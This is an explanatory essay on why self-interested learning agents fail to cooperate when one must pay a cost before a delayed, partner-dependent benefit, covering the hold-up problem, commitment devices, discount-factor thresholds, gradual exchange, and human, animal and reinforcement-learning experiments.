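# Commitment and Cooperation Among Learning Agents When Costs Come Before Benefits

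## The problem: paying first and trusting the other to follow

Cooperation between self-interested agents often requires one agent to bear a cost now for a benefit that arrives later and depends on another agent. For example, a family pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for a year, or a supplier retools its factory to make a part that only one customer buys. The agent that goes first has to trust the other to follow, but the other may do better by not following.

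Most of the agents discussed here are computer programs that learn. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs act in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect more of its own numerical reward. Saying that a program prefers an outcome means only that the outcome brings it more reward.

A designer who controls all the agents can try to make them care about each other's reward, for instance by training each one on social welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards. But agents often work for different owners. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of an agent with access to its user's bank account. The user does not want the agent to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets a demanding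 task for an agent that learns only from its own reward. The agent must sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and win over a partner that would otherwise defect, meaning take the benefit without bearing the cost. An agent that cooperates with anyone who asks would do well with a cooperative partner but lose steadily to one that defects.

### A works first

Two agents, A and B, can each do one job for the other. A job costs the worker 4 and gives the other agent 10. A's turn comes first, and if A works, B receives its 10 at once. B's turn comes three steps later. If both work, each ends with 6, and social welfare is 12.

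B moves last. When its turn comes, it already has the 10 from A, so it would lose 4 by working and gain nothing. B therefore does not work. A foresees this and knows it would lose 4 by working but get 0 by staying idle, so it never starts, and both end with 0.

B is tempted only by the 4 it would save in costs, because nothing it does at step three can affect the 10. A gains nothing by cheating and would start if it knew that B would work in return. The exchange fails because of B's choice at step three, even though B has not yet had to make it.

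David Hume described two farmers who both lose their harvests, in a passage that begins "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow". *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) discusses this example alongside the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anybody should keep a bargain once the other party has already performed. Hume's farmers lose their harvests because the one who must help first expects the other to reason like the Foole.

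Economists call this the hold-up problem, though they usually define it a little more narrowly. In *The Hold-up Problem*, Che and Sákovics (2006) define it by an investment that is specific to one relationship, where the trading partner can seize part of the return after the investor has paid. Suppose A spends 6 on equipment that makes something worth 10 to B and nothing to anyone else, and the two settle the price only afterward. The 6 is already spent, so they bargain over the full 10, and an even split gives A 5. A would lose 1 on a project that would earn the pair 4, so A doesn't buy the equipment. In the example with the two jobs, B takes everything instead of a share, but in both cases the problem arises because A's cost is sunk before B decides.

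Researchers have begun to build the problem into training environments. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) includes one in which a dependency setting of 0.85 makes the weaker agent's payoff depend largely on the stronger agent. If the stronger agent takes all it can in one step, it ruins the relationship's productive capacity for the rest of the episode and so reduces its own later gains. B faces no such loss, because A and B have only one exchange.

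### The standard games

Suppose that A and B had to choose at the same moment, neither knowing what the other would do. Their payoffs would be these:

| | B works | B does not work |
|---|---|---|
| A works | A 6, B 6 | A −4, B 10 |
| A does not work | A 10, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both keep silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines the game by the order of four payoffs, which from highest to lowest are for exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being the lone cooperator. Here they are 10, 6, 0 and −4. According to the entry, the dilemma remains when one player moves first.

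*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form, the donation game. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, where b is larger than c. Defecting neither costs nor gives anything. Suppose A and B play a donation game with c = 4 and b = 10, and the two halves of the game are three steps apart.

In the public goods game, each member of a group may pay into a pot, the pot grows by some factor smaller than the number of members, and everybody gets an equal share whether they paid or not. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a factor of 1.5 and three players, who in effect start with 1 each. If all three pay in, each ends with 1.5, compared with 1 if nobody does. But a player who holds back while the other two pay ends with 2, because each unit paid in returns only 0.5 to the payer.

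All of these are social dilemmas, in which each agent is tempted to defect even though all do better if all cooperate. To predict what self-interested agents will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the table, both agents working is not an equilibrium, because either could go from 6 to 10 by stopping. Both refusing is one, because an agent that started working alone would drop from 0 to −4.

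In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose B could also wreck A's crop, losing 1 itself and making A lose 8, and threatened to do so unless A worked. If A works, it loses 4 instead of 8, and B never has to carry out the threat. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because if A did refuse, B would only lose 1 by wrecking the crop. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to remain an equilibrium from every point the game can reach, which excludes such threats. In the original example, without the crop-wrecking, nobody works in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

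Real systems behave this way. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four one-shot social dilemmas and told them to maximize their own points. The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2, almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less than that in the public goods game. A more capable model has no obvious reason to cooperate, since defection is the correct choice under those instructions.

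Learning agents usually make a sequence of choices rather than a single one, and the standard model for this is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, the actions the agents jointly take in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a separate reward for each agent. For A and B, the state records whether A has worked and how many steps have passed. An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each situation it can observe. For example, B's policy might be to work with probability 0.1 if A has worked and never otherwise.

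An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so A initially values the full exchange at 3.29 rather than 6.

When B chooses, its cost is immediate and no benefit follows, so it refuses whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. How much B values the future matters only when the two will meet again. Geng and colleagues show that if the same pair plays the donation game repeatedly, cooperation can be stable once γ exceeds c/b, which is 0.4 with these numbers and no delay.

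Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) name the wider class in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. A social dilemma is intertemporal if defecting is the best policy over a short enough horizon, but general cooperation brings higher rewards in the long run. In one of their games, agents can either pick apples immediately or clean up the waste that stops new apples from growing.

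### Three obstacles that look alike

Learning agents can fail to cooperate because they have an incentive to defect, because of a problem in how they learn, or because they have no way to make a promise believable. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. The failure is usually blamed on selfishness, but even if the agents are selfish, that may not be why they failed to cooperate.

The payoffs give B an incentive to defect. B saves 4 by not working, and better reasoning or longer training will only make B more certain that defecting is better.

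Learning agents can fail to cooperate even when neither would gain by abandoning a joint effort. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly struggled to settle on the joint hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the difficulty disappears if the hunters move one after the other, because once the first hunts stag, the second has every reason to join, but taking turns does not solve the problem for A and B.

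Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, model how learning can keep agents from cooperating. Two agents play a public goods game in an environment that can collapse. Each defector raises the chance of collapse by 0.1 per step. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 per step until the environment recovers, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. For each discount factor, the agents learned from 250 random pairs of starting strategies. Below a discount factor of 0.7, every pair ended up defecting, and above 0.85, every pair cooperated. Between these values, the outcome depended only on the starting strategies, so two agents can learn to defect permanently even though cooperation would also have been stable. The model replaces noisy trial and error with smooth equations, so the exact thresholds apply only to this example.

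Hughes and colleagues point to a more specific difficulty, credit assignment. The agent has to connect a defection now with harm that shows up much later, after much else has happened.

Learning agents can also cooperate when they would do better by defecting. Geng and colleagues study agents that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and pick at random with probability ε. In a one-shot donation game, where defection always gives the higher payoff, agents that start with optimistic estimates can settle into mostly cooperating if ε stays below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.37 for c = 4 and b = 10. They cooperate because they have not explored enough to correct their estimates, and with more exploration the cooperation disappears. A rising count of cooperative acts during training therefore does not prove that cooperation has become worthwhile.

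B could still promise A today that it will work at step three, but it would say so whether or not it meant to, so A learns nothing from the promise. Game theorists call this cheap talk. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates such commitment problems from failures of information, because both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know everything relevant, and further understanding or communication would not help them.

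Oddly, B is worse off because it is free to defect. If B could commit in advance to cooperating at step three, it would end with 6, but it cannot, so it gets 0. B's incentive to defect depends on what it would gain at step three, while the believability of its promise depends on whether B can bind itself beforehand and whether A can verify that it has.

Hobbes and Hume both answered that someone who breaks a promise still has to deal with other people afterwards. Hume wrote that such a person faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". Vanderschraaf finds this reply inconclusive because it depends on what the members of a society know about one another, and a cheat who can hide his breaches may keep his good name. The argument is weaker still for software agents. As Wyse and colleagues note, people can start and terminate them at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose.

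### What a commitment changes

A commitment device is anything that makes a promise costly or impossible to break. Some devices remove actions. For example, a program that B cannot stop might do B's job at step three whenever A has worked, so B cannot refuse. Other devices change payoffs. B might hand over a deposit of 5 that it loses if it doesn't work, so refusing costs 5 and working costs only 4. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls the first kind "hard" and the second "soft".

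Either kind is useless unless A knows about it and can verify it, since binding B is meant to give A something to rely on. A public record of B's past dealings helps mainly by giving A this knowledge or a way to check it. Letting A read B's code before A decides does the same, although Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, warn that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

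The promise must also come from B and be conditional on A's work. If B binds itself to work at step three no matter what, A gets 10 by staying idle and 6 by working, so A stays idle and B ends with −4. If A binds itself to work, B collects 10 without working and A ends with −4. If B makes a binding promise to work *if A has worked*, A gets 6 by working and 0 by staying idle, so A works and both end with 6.

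Zhu and colleagues make the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation. When both agents choose at once, they can use a conditional commitment, a binding promise to cooperate only if the other agent also commits.

Agents may not use a commitment device even when it is well designed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that payment contracts and third-party mediators can each support the cooperative outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as can repetition if another round is likely enough. But it is also an equilibrium for every agent to reject every contract and defect, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to sign. Even with a device that corrects the incentives and makes promises credible, agents must still learn to use it.

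A designer should first calculate what each agent gains by defecting at each point where it could (for B, 4 at step three), then check whether the benefits of repeated dealings already outweigh that gain. Binding is needed only if they don't. In that case, the designer chooses which promise to bind and with what device, and bases the size of any deposit or penalty on the gain from defecting. The agents are then trained with the device in place, and what they have learned is tested against partners that try to exploit it.

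## Calculating when delay makes defection pay

With γ = 0.9, A and B both want their exchange to happen. At the start, it is worth 3.29 to A and 10 − 0.729 × 4 = 7.08 to B, who gets 10 at once and loses 4 three steps later. At step three, however, B still gains 4 by stopping.

The delay reduces the present value of A's reward. If γ were below about 0.737, 10 × γ³ would be less than 4, and A would turn down the exchange even if B were certain to work. The delay also reduces how much B minds the work it will owe. Before A works, B discounts that effort to 2.92, but by step three the same effort counts as the full 4. A binding promise is therefore easiest to get from B early on.

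Now suppose A and B keep swapping jobs indefinitely, one job every three steps, and A will stop for good if B ever skips a turn. At step three, B faces the same choice A faced at the start, whether to give up 4 now to get 10 three steps later. B works if γ is at least 0.737. At γ = 0.9, carrying on has a net value of about 7.02 to B, compared with 0 for stopping.

### How much delay repetition can bear

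A's threat is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then never cooperating again. The threat is credible because once one agent has stopped for good, the other can only lose by continuing to work. It is also the harshest punishment available here, since an agent can always get 0 by refusing to work. If grim trigger can't keep two agents cooperating in every round, a milder response can't either.

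We can calculate how much delay cooperation can withstand using a donation game in which both agents choose at every step and each benefit b arrives k steps after its cost c. If both always cooperate, each round is worth γᵏb − c to each agent, where γ is the discount factor per step. The discounted sum over all rounds is (γᵏb − c)/(1 − γ).

Suppose one agent defects and its partner sees this at once. The partner has already cooperated in that round, so the defector still collects one more benefit, worth γᵏb. From the next step on, neither pays or receives anything new. Benefits already on their way arrive whether or not the agent defects, so they don't affect the choice. Cooperation therefore holds when

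(γᵏb − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ γᵏb, which simplifies to **γᵏ⁺¹b ≥ c**.

A defector saves c today but loses the benefit its partner would have sent tomorrow, which would have arrived k steps later. With no delay, defection doesn't pay if γ is at least c/b, which is the condition from Geng and colleagues.

Often the partner can't see the choice itself and learns of a defection only when the benefit fails to arrive. It then goes on cooperating for k more steps, and the defector collects k + 1 benefits instead of one. Together these are worth γᵏb(1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes

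**γ²ᵏ⁺¹b ≥ c**.

The delay now counts twice, because the partner needs k steps to notice the defection and the partner's response takes another k steps to affect the defector.

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exponent can be at most 10, because 3 × 0.9¹⁰ is 1.05 and 3 × 0.9¹¹ is 0.94. The longest tolerable delay is 9 steps if defection is visible at once, but only 4 if it isn't. For other discount factors, with the same b and c, the longest delays are:

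| γ | Partner sees defection at once | Partner sees only that the benefit is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 108 steps | 54 steps |

Before adding a deposit or a contract, a designer should compare the actual delay with these two columns. At γ = 0.9, delays of 5 to 9 steps break cooperation only because neither agent can see what the other has done, so a reliable log of each agent's actions would be enough to restore it. At a delay of 10 steps, cooperation would still leave both agents slightly better off than mutual defection, but even a perfect log couldn't sustain it.

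If the cost also comes late, j steps after an agent chooses to cooperate, and the agent can't escape it in the meantime, the first condition becomes γᵏ⁺¹b ≥ γʲc. The delay that matters is then how far the benefit lags behind the cost. If both arrive equally late, the delay cancels out and the condition is again γb ≥ c.

All these conditions concern whether cooperation can be stable. Whether agents that learn by trial and error ever get there is a separate matter.

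### Groups and known endings

In a public goods game, suppose each contribution costs c and produces b, which all n members share equally after k steps. The contributor gets back γᵏb/n after discounting, so in a single round it does better by not contributing whenever that return is less than c.

Delay can therefore create a social dilemma where there was none. Suppose three agents can each pay 1 into a pot that multiplies contributions by 3.6. Each gets back 1.2 from its own contribution, so it does better by contributing, whatever the others do. If the pot pays out two steps later, that 1.2 is worth 0.97 at γ = 0.9, and each agent does better by not contributing.

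When the group plays repeatedly, all its members can threaten to stop for good once anybody holds back. The agent that holds back saves c and collects its share of the others' contributions for one more round. By the same steps as before, cooperation holds when

γᵏb × (1 + γ(n − 1))/n ≥ c.

If the members notice a defection only when the pot is smaller than it should be, γᵏ⁺¹ replaces the γ inside the brackets. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used, with three players and a factor of 1.5, the longest tolerable delay at γ = 0.9 is 3 steps if everyone sees who contributes and 1 step if they see only the pot.

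The threat is also less targeted in a group. If the pot is short, the members can infer that somebody held back, but not who. Their only response is for everyone to stop contributing, which punishes the members who contributed as well as the one who didn't.

Grim trigger also fails if the agents know which round is the last. Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because no later round follows in which they could be punished. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Late detection increases the number of final rounds in which defection can't be punished. If a missing benefit takes four rounds to show, a defection in round 96 is discovered only after both agents have made their choices in round 100, so neither can punish a defection in any of the last five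 rounds.

Training environments often run for a fixed number of steps, and an agent that can observe the step count may learn to defect near the end. A random ending avoids this but makes delayed benefits less certain. If the game ends with probability 0.05 after each step, and any benefits still on their way are lost, the agents should use a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 instead of 0.9. The longest tolerable delays in the two-agent example then fall from 9 steps to 6 and from 4 steps to 3.

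### Splitting the exchange into small steps

A and B have only one exchange, but they could break it into pieces. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to give first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one small amount.

Suppose A and B each divide their job into ten pieces, and each piece lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4 and raises the other agent's by 1. They take turns doing one piece at a time, starting with A. The most A can lose is now 0.4 instead of 4. If B skips its first piece, it avoids a loss of 0.4 but gives up nine further rounds worth 0.6 each, ignoring discounting.

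This fails at the tenth piece, because B gains nothing by doing its last one, so A won't do its own last one either. B then has no reason to do its ninth, and the exchange unravels as the 100 rounds did.

The agents can avoid the problem if the pieces keep shrinking and there is no last piece. Suppose they each do half the job, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. After A has done the first half, B can save 2 by stopping, but it loses the rest of the exchange, which is worth 3 to it. At its next turn, B can save 1 but loses 1.5. Both amounts halve each turn, so B always loses more than it saves by stopping.

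Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, work out the general case for a seller whose investment benefits a buyer. No contract can cover the investment, and the buyer can use whatever the seller has built without paying for it. If the seller had to invest everything first, it would invest nothing. In their solution, the seller invests a small amount, the buyer sees this and repays it, and chance then determines whether the relationship continues. If either side fails to do its part, both stop for good.

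The buyer will repay an instalment as long as it is no larger than the surplus the buyer expects to lose by ending the relationship. As the project nears completion, the buyer has less surplus left to lose, so the instalments have to shrink.

In their numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer. The ideal investment is 1, which produces a surplus of 1, and the relationship breaks down with probability 0.1 after each instalment. The first instalment is 0.20, and by their formula the next four are about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. If the relationship ends after the first instalment, the pair has achieved 70% of the best possible surplus, and if it ends after the fifth, 91%. Total investment never exceeds 0.81, but the shortfall from the ideal disappears as the chance of a breakdown approaches zero.

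This is the best of several equilibria, and in the worst one nobody invests. It also requires that splitting the work costs nothing and that the buyer can observe every instalment. Some real contracts come close to this. Pitchford and Snyder point to "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contracts, which US federal, state and local governments use for billions of dollars of construction and renovation. The buyer orders work in stages and can end the arrangement after any stage.

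*Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) applies the same idea to software agents that trade without an outside authority to enforce the deal. The method suits this setting because an agent can easily vanish, and data or computing time is easier to divide into small units than a house is. At every step, each agent must have more to gain from completing the trade than from disappearing with what it holds.

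But a job can't be divided forever. Once A and B reach the smallest practical piece, both know it is the last, and B needs some other reason to do it. A deposit would work, and with ten equal pieces it would only need to be slightly more than 0.4, compared with more than 4 for the undivided job.

Splitting the exchange also takes time. If each turn still comes three steps after the previous one, twenty turns take 57 steps, and A's initial value for the whole exchange falls from 3.29 to about 0.70 at γ = 0.9. The agents lose most of the surplus to waiting, so small pieces help only when the agents can exchange them quickly.

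Taking turns can fail for a different reason when agents share the cost of a single project. In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects Without Commitment* (1991), partners alternate in contributing until the project is complete, and nobody gets a contribution back. The game has only one subgame-perfect path, on which the partners may leave a project unfinished even though it is worth more than it costs. The result is efficient if they make pledges instead and pay only once the pledges cover the full cost. Such a pledge is a conditional commitment, so no partner pays for a project that never gets built.

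### How people respond to delay

These calculations assume that agents care only about their own reward. People often cooperate even in one-shot games with strangers, where purely self-interested players would not. Delay might still change how often people cooperate.

Kölle and Lauer (2024), in *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, tested this by varying the timing of the costs and benefits of cooperation separately. In the experiment, described in their 2020 working paper, 248 students played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so each token contributed returned half a token to every member.

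Students received the money they had kept either after one day or after twelve months, and the same went for their share of the group's money. Contributing means giving up money one could have kept, so paying out the kept money later delays the cost of cooperating.

| Kept money paid after | Group money paid after | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed nothing | Contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
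| 1 day | 1 day | 9.6 | 22% | 25% |
| 1 day | 12 months | 4.6 | 46% | 5% |
| 12 months | 1 day | 16.4 | 9% | 71% |
| 12 months | 12 months | About the same as with no delay | 32% | 33% |

Delaying the benefits cut contributions by 52%, and delaying the costs raised them by 71%. Delaying both did not change contributions significantly, as one would expect if people discount costs and benefits equally.

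Kölle and Lauer trace the change to several causes. The first is impatience, which they measured by offering students a choice between €50 after a day and a larger sum after a year. The more patient students contributed more when only the benefits came late and less when only the costs did. Patience made no difference when there was no delay, so patient people aren't just more cooperative in general.

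When the benefits came late, the students also expected the rest of the group to contribute less. But they cut their own contributions below what they expected from the others. With no delay, they contributed 0.95 tokens for each token they expected from the others on average, compared with 0.64 when the benefits came late. In a separate task, the students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, so they did not have to guess what the others would do. They still offered 1.6 tokens less when the benefits came late and 3 tokens more when the costs came late.

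The students might have thought that contributing less was acceptable if the benefits were a year away. To test this, Kölle and Lauer asked another 374 people to rate how socially appropriate each contribution was. In all four versions, the raters considered it most appropriate to match the others, so delay made the norm more costly to follow without changing it.

In a second experiment, with 188 new students, Kölle and Lauer looked for the return that would make up for the delay. With late benefits, each contributed token would have to return 0.96 tokens to every member instead of 0.5, an increase of 92%. Most of that increase was needed to offset the students' pessimism about each other. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits* (2018), Kölle and Lauer convert this into a yearly discount rate of about 50%. When people choose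 only for themselves, the rate is typically around 30%.

Late costs encourage cooperation only if the agent is bound to pay them. The students couldn't change their minds after leaving the laboratory, because the experimenters arranged all the bank transfers the same day, including those due a year later. B also pays late, but it can still refuse at step three, so the students' results don't show that it would be a reliable partner. With the same return of 0.5 per token and γ = 0.9, even an entirely selfish agent would contribute if its cost fell at least seven steps after the benefit, but it would also back out when the cost came due if it could.

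Because the students played only once, these results can't show whether delay weakens the threat of retaliation. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) reviews a closer test, in which participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payments spread over weeks or months. They cooperated less when the payments came later.

Persson and colleagues also describe a test of a decision much like B's. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the second player decides how much to return. Making the second player wait up to three weeks before deciding had no substantial effect on how much either player sent. Presumably, people who feel obliged to repay still feel that way three weeks later. An agent trained only on its own reward has no such obligation.

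### Birds that discount steeply

Animals offer a more direct test because many discount very steeply. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite estimates that the first second of waiting can cut the value of food to an animal by as much as half. They tested eight blue jays, each in a compartment next to a second jay that the researchers controlled. The subject got four food pellets if both birds cooperated, six if it alone defected, two if both defected and none if it alone cooperated.

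The experimenters had the controlled bird either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. They also either made the food available after every play or let it collect in a transparent box that opened after every fourth play. With the box, a defecting jay's gain and loss of food usually came in the same delivery, so the loss no longer seemed so far away.

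All the jays cooperated at first, because the experimenters started them on a version of the game in which cooperating got them more food. They then played about 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma under each combination. Cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food collected in the box. Against a partner that always defected, cooperation fell toward zero with or without the box. When the partner played tit-for-tat but the food came immediately, five of the eight jays gradually stopped cooperating and the other three continued.

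The threshold for these payoffs helps explain why. Against tit-for-tat, a jay that cooperates gives up two pellets now and gains four on the next play, so cooperating is worthwhile only if food on the next play is worth at least half as much as food now. A bird that values food half as much after a one-second delay would be at or below that threshold even if the plays were only a second apart. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating brings no future benefit, so patience makes no difference.

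Other results are consistent with this. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon* by Green, Price and Hamburger (1995), pigeons generally defected even against tit-for-tat. Stevens and Stephens (2004) note that in an earlier experiment, jays failed to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but readily cooperated when there was no temptation to cheat. Because the partner in the jay experiment followed a program, the experiment shows when a bird will keep cooperating with a reliable reciprocator, but not whether two birds would start reciprocating on their own.

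*Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* (Chia and Dubois, 2017) tested pairs of zebra finches in which both birds took turns choosing whether to cooperate. A bird that cooperated gave up two seeds and its mate got five, the same ratio as in A's and B's jobs. Self-controlled pairs cooperated 41% of the time and impulsive pairs 27%. Self-controlled birds cooperated about two-thirds of the time after their mate had cooperated and a quarter of the time after it had defected. Impulsive birds cooperated about 30% of the time whatever their mate had done.

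In this study, Chia and Dubois counted how often a bird bumped into a transparent cylinder instead of going around it to reach the food inside. The task tests whether a bird can hold back an automatic response. A bird could do badly on it without discounting the future steeply, so the study doesn't measure discounting, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about that. It had only two pairs of each kind. If the result holds up, it concerns the other half of the jay experiment, because a bird that doesn't respond to what its partner did gives that partner no reason to cooperate.

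### When later payouts help

In *Decelerated invasion and waning moon patterns in public goods games with delayed distribution*, Szolnoki and Perc (2013) found a case where delay helps cooperation. Their simulated players sit on a large square grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators pay into their groups' pots every round, but each group divides its pot only once every τ rounds. Every round, players may copy a neighbor's strategy, and are more likely to if the neighbor has earned more on average over the last τ rounds.

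When the pot multiplied contributions by 3.6, the share of cooperators rose as the delay τ increased and then fell again. Without a delay, a defector next to a cluster of cooperators earns a lot immediately, so its neighbors copy it and defection spreads. A moderate delay makes both defectors and cooperators wait for their payoffs, but it holds back defectors more, because cooperators already spread more slowly, since they need other cooperators around them to do well.

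If the delay is too long, large sums build up in the pots, and a defector that happens to be surrounded by cooperators at payout can collect what many earlier cooperators paid in. Its neighbors copy it, and defection spreads into the cluster. With 50 rounds between payouts, cooperators could no longer take over the whole grid at any multiplier up to 5. In a version where the pots lost 1% of their value each round, cooperators died out when payouts came at least once every three rounds and did best when they came every eight.

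This result depends on players copying their neighbors on a grid. Szolnoki and Perc state that these effects can't arise in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone and no clusters form. Their players also don't plan ahead or withhold cooperation from a defector, so there is no threat for the delay to weaken. The result could matter for a large population of agents that copy successful neighbors. A and B learn from their own rewards and have no neighbors to copy, so a later payout only increases k.

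## Why learning agents can miss cooperation that would pay

Suppose a program now does B's job three steps after A works, so A is certain to get its 10. At γ = 0.9, working is worth 3.29 to A and staying idle is worth 0. A learning agent has to find this out from its own rewards, and the first reward it gets for working is a loss of 4.

### What one update does

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, keeps an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the agent corrects its estimate for the action it just took:

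**new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)**

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Let α be 0.1, and let every estimate start at 0.

The first time A works, it loses 4, and its estimate for working drops to −0.4. Three steps later A receives the 10, but this raises only the estimate for that step, from 0 to 1. With each further exchange, a little of this increase passes back one more step. After four exchanges, A's estimate for working is about −1.37, and the 10 has added less than 0.001 to it. A has to work 39 times before the estimate rises above 0.

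After the first loss, A estimates that staying idle is better than working, so it works only when it explores. With ε = 0.1, A picks at random on a tenth of its turns, and half of those picks are to work, so 39 attempts take about 780 turns. Designers often lower ε during training, so A may stop exploring before its estimate for working turns positive.

In this example, credit assignment is easy to fix. If A waits three steps and then updates with all the rewards from an exchange, its estimate moves to +0.33 after the first exchange.

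Policy-gradient agents adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected. That return includes the later reward of 10 from the start of learning, but it also includes every other reward that followed the action. If other events give the return a standard deviation of 10, and cooperating changes it by 1, the agent needs about 800 samples of each action before the difference is twice its standard error. Actor-critic agents combine the two methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return.

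The signal is even weaker when agents share the benefit. In the three-player public goods game with a factor of 1.5, a player gets back 0.5 from each unit it contributes, while the other two players' choices can change its reward by up to 1.

The partner may also be learning. Suppose B decides for itself again and currently works with probability 0.1. Working is then worth −3.27 to A, so A is right to stay idle. A gains by going first only if B works at least 55% of the time. While A stays idle, B never faces the choice and has nothing to learn from, so both agents can be stuck even if their estimates are accurate.

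### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested learning agents on two games that combine these difficulties and have since become standard tests. In both games, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees only the area near it and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Each episode starts with just enough waste to stop growth altogether. To make apples grow, an agent has to leave the orchard and remove waste from the river, which earns it no reward. The agents that stayed in the orchard can then pick the new apples first.

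In Harvest, agents have to hold back instead of doing extra work. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. With three or more nearby, an apple has a 5% chance of regrowing each step, so it takes 20 steps on average. It takes 50 steps with two nearby and 200 with one, and with none it never regrows. An agent that leaves an apple alone gives up a reward of 1 now for faster regrowth later, and any of the other four agents may collect what grows. At γ = 0.99, an apple 200 steps away is worth only 0.13 even to an agent that is sure to get it.

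In both games, agents can also fine each other, which costs the user 1 and the target 50.

The selfish agents, trained with a standard actor-critic method, failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Hughes and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward when it was ahead of the others, which they compare to guilt, or behind them, which they compare to envy. Because agents collect apples at different times, the comparison used running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

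Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five agents that felt guilt, two consistently cleaned the river. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining the others when they took too many. However, the group lost a lot of reward to these fines.

Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties act as an early warning, because the agent receives them almost immediately, while overharvesting does its damage much later. When they delayed the penalties to test this, the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that selfish agents would have cooperated if they had been better at credit assignment, because the penalties also changed the agents' goals. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and the method worked only when most of the group was guilty.

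Selfish agents also failed to cooperate in later work, but inequity aversion proved less dependable. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how to divide reward between itself and the others. They trained populations of 30, drawing five agents at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The selfish populations learned to stop fining each other but never learned to cooperate. In Cleanup their average collective return was −10, compared with 564 for agents whose target was for all the reward to go to others. Agents with a target of an equal split got only 1, perhaps because a group with no apples is already equal. Populations with varied but mostly altruistic targets did best, at 1,939.

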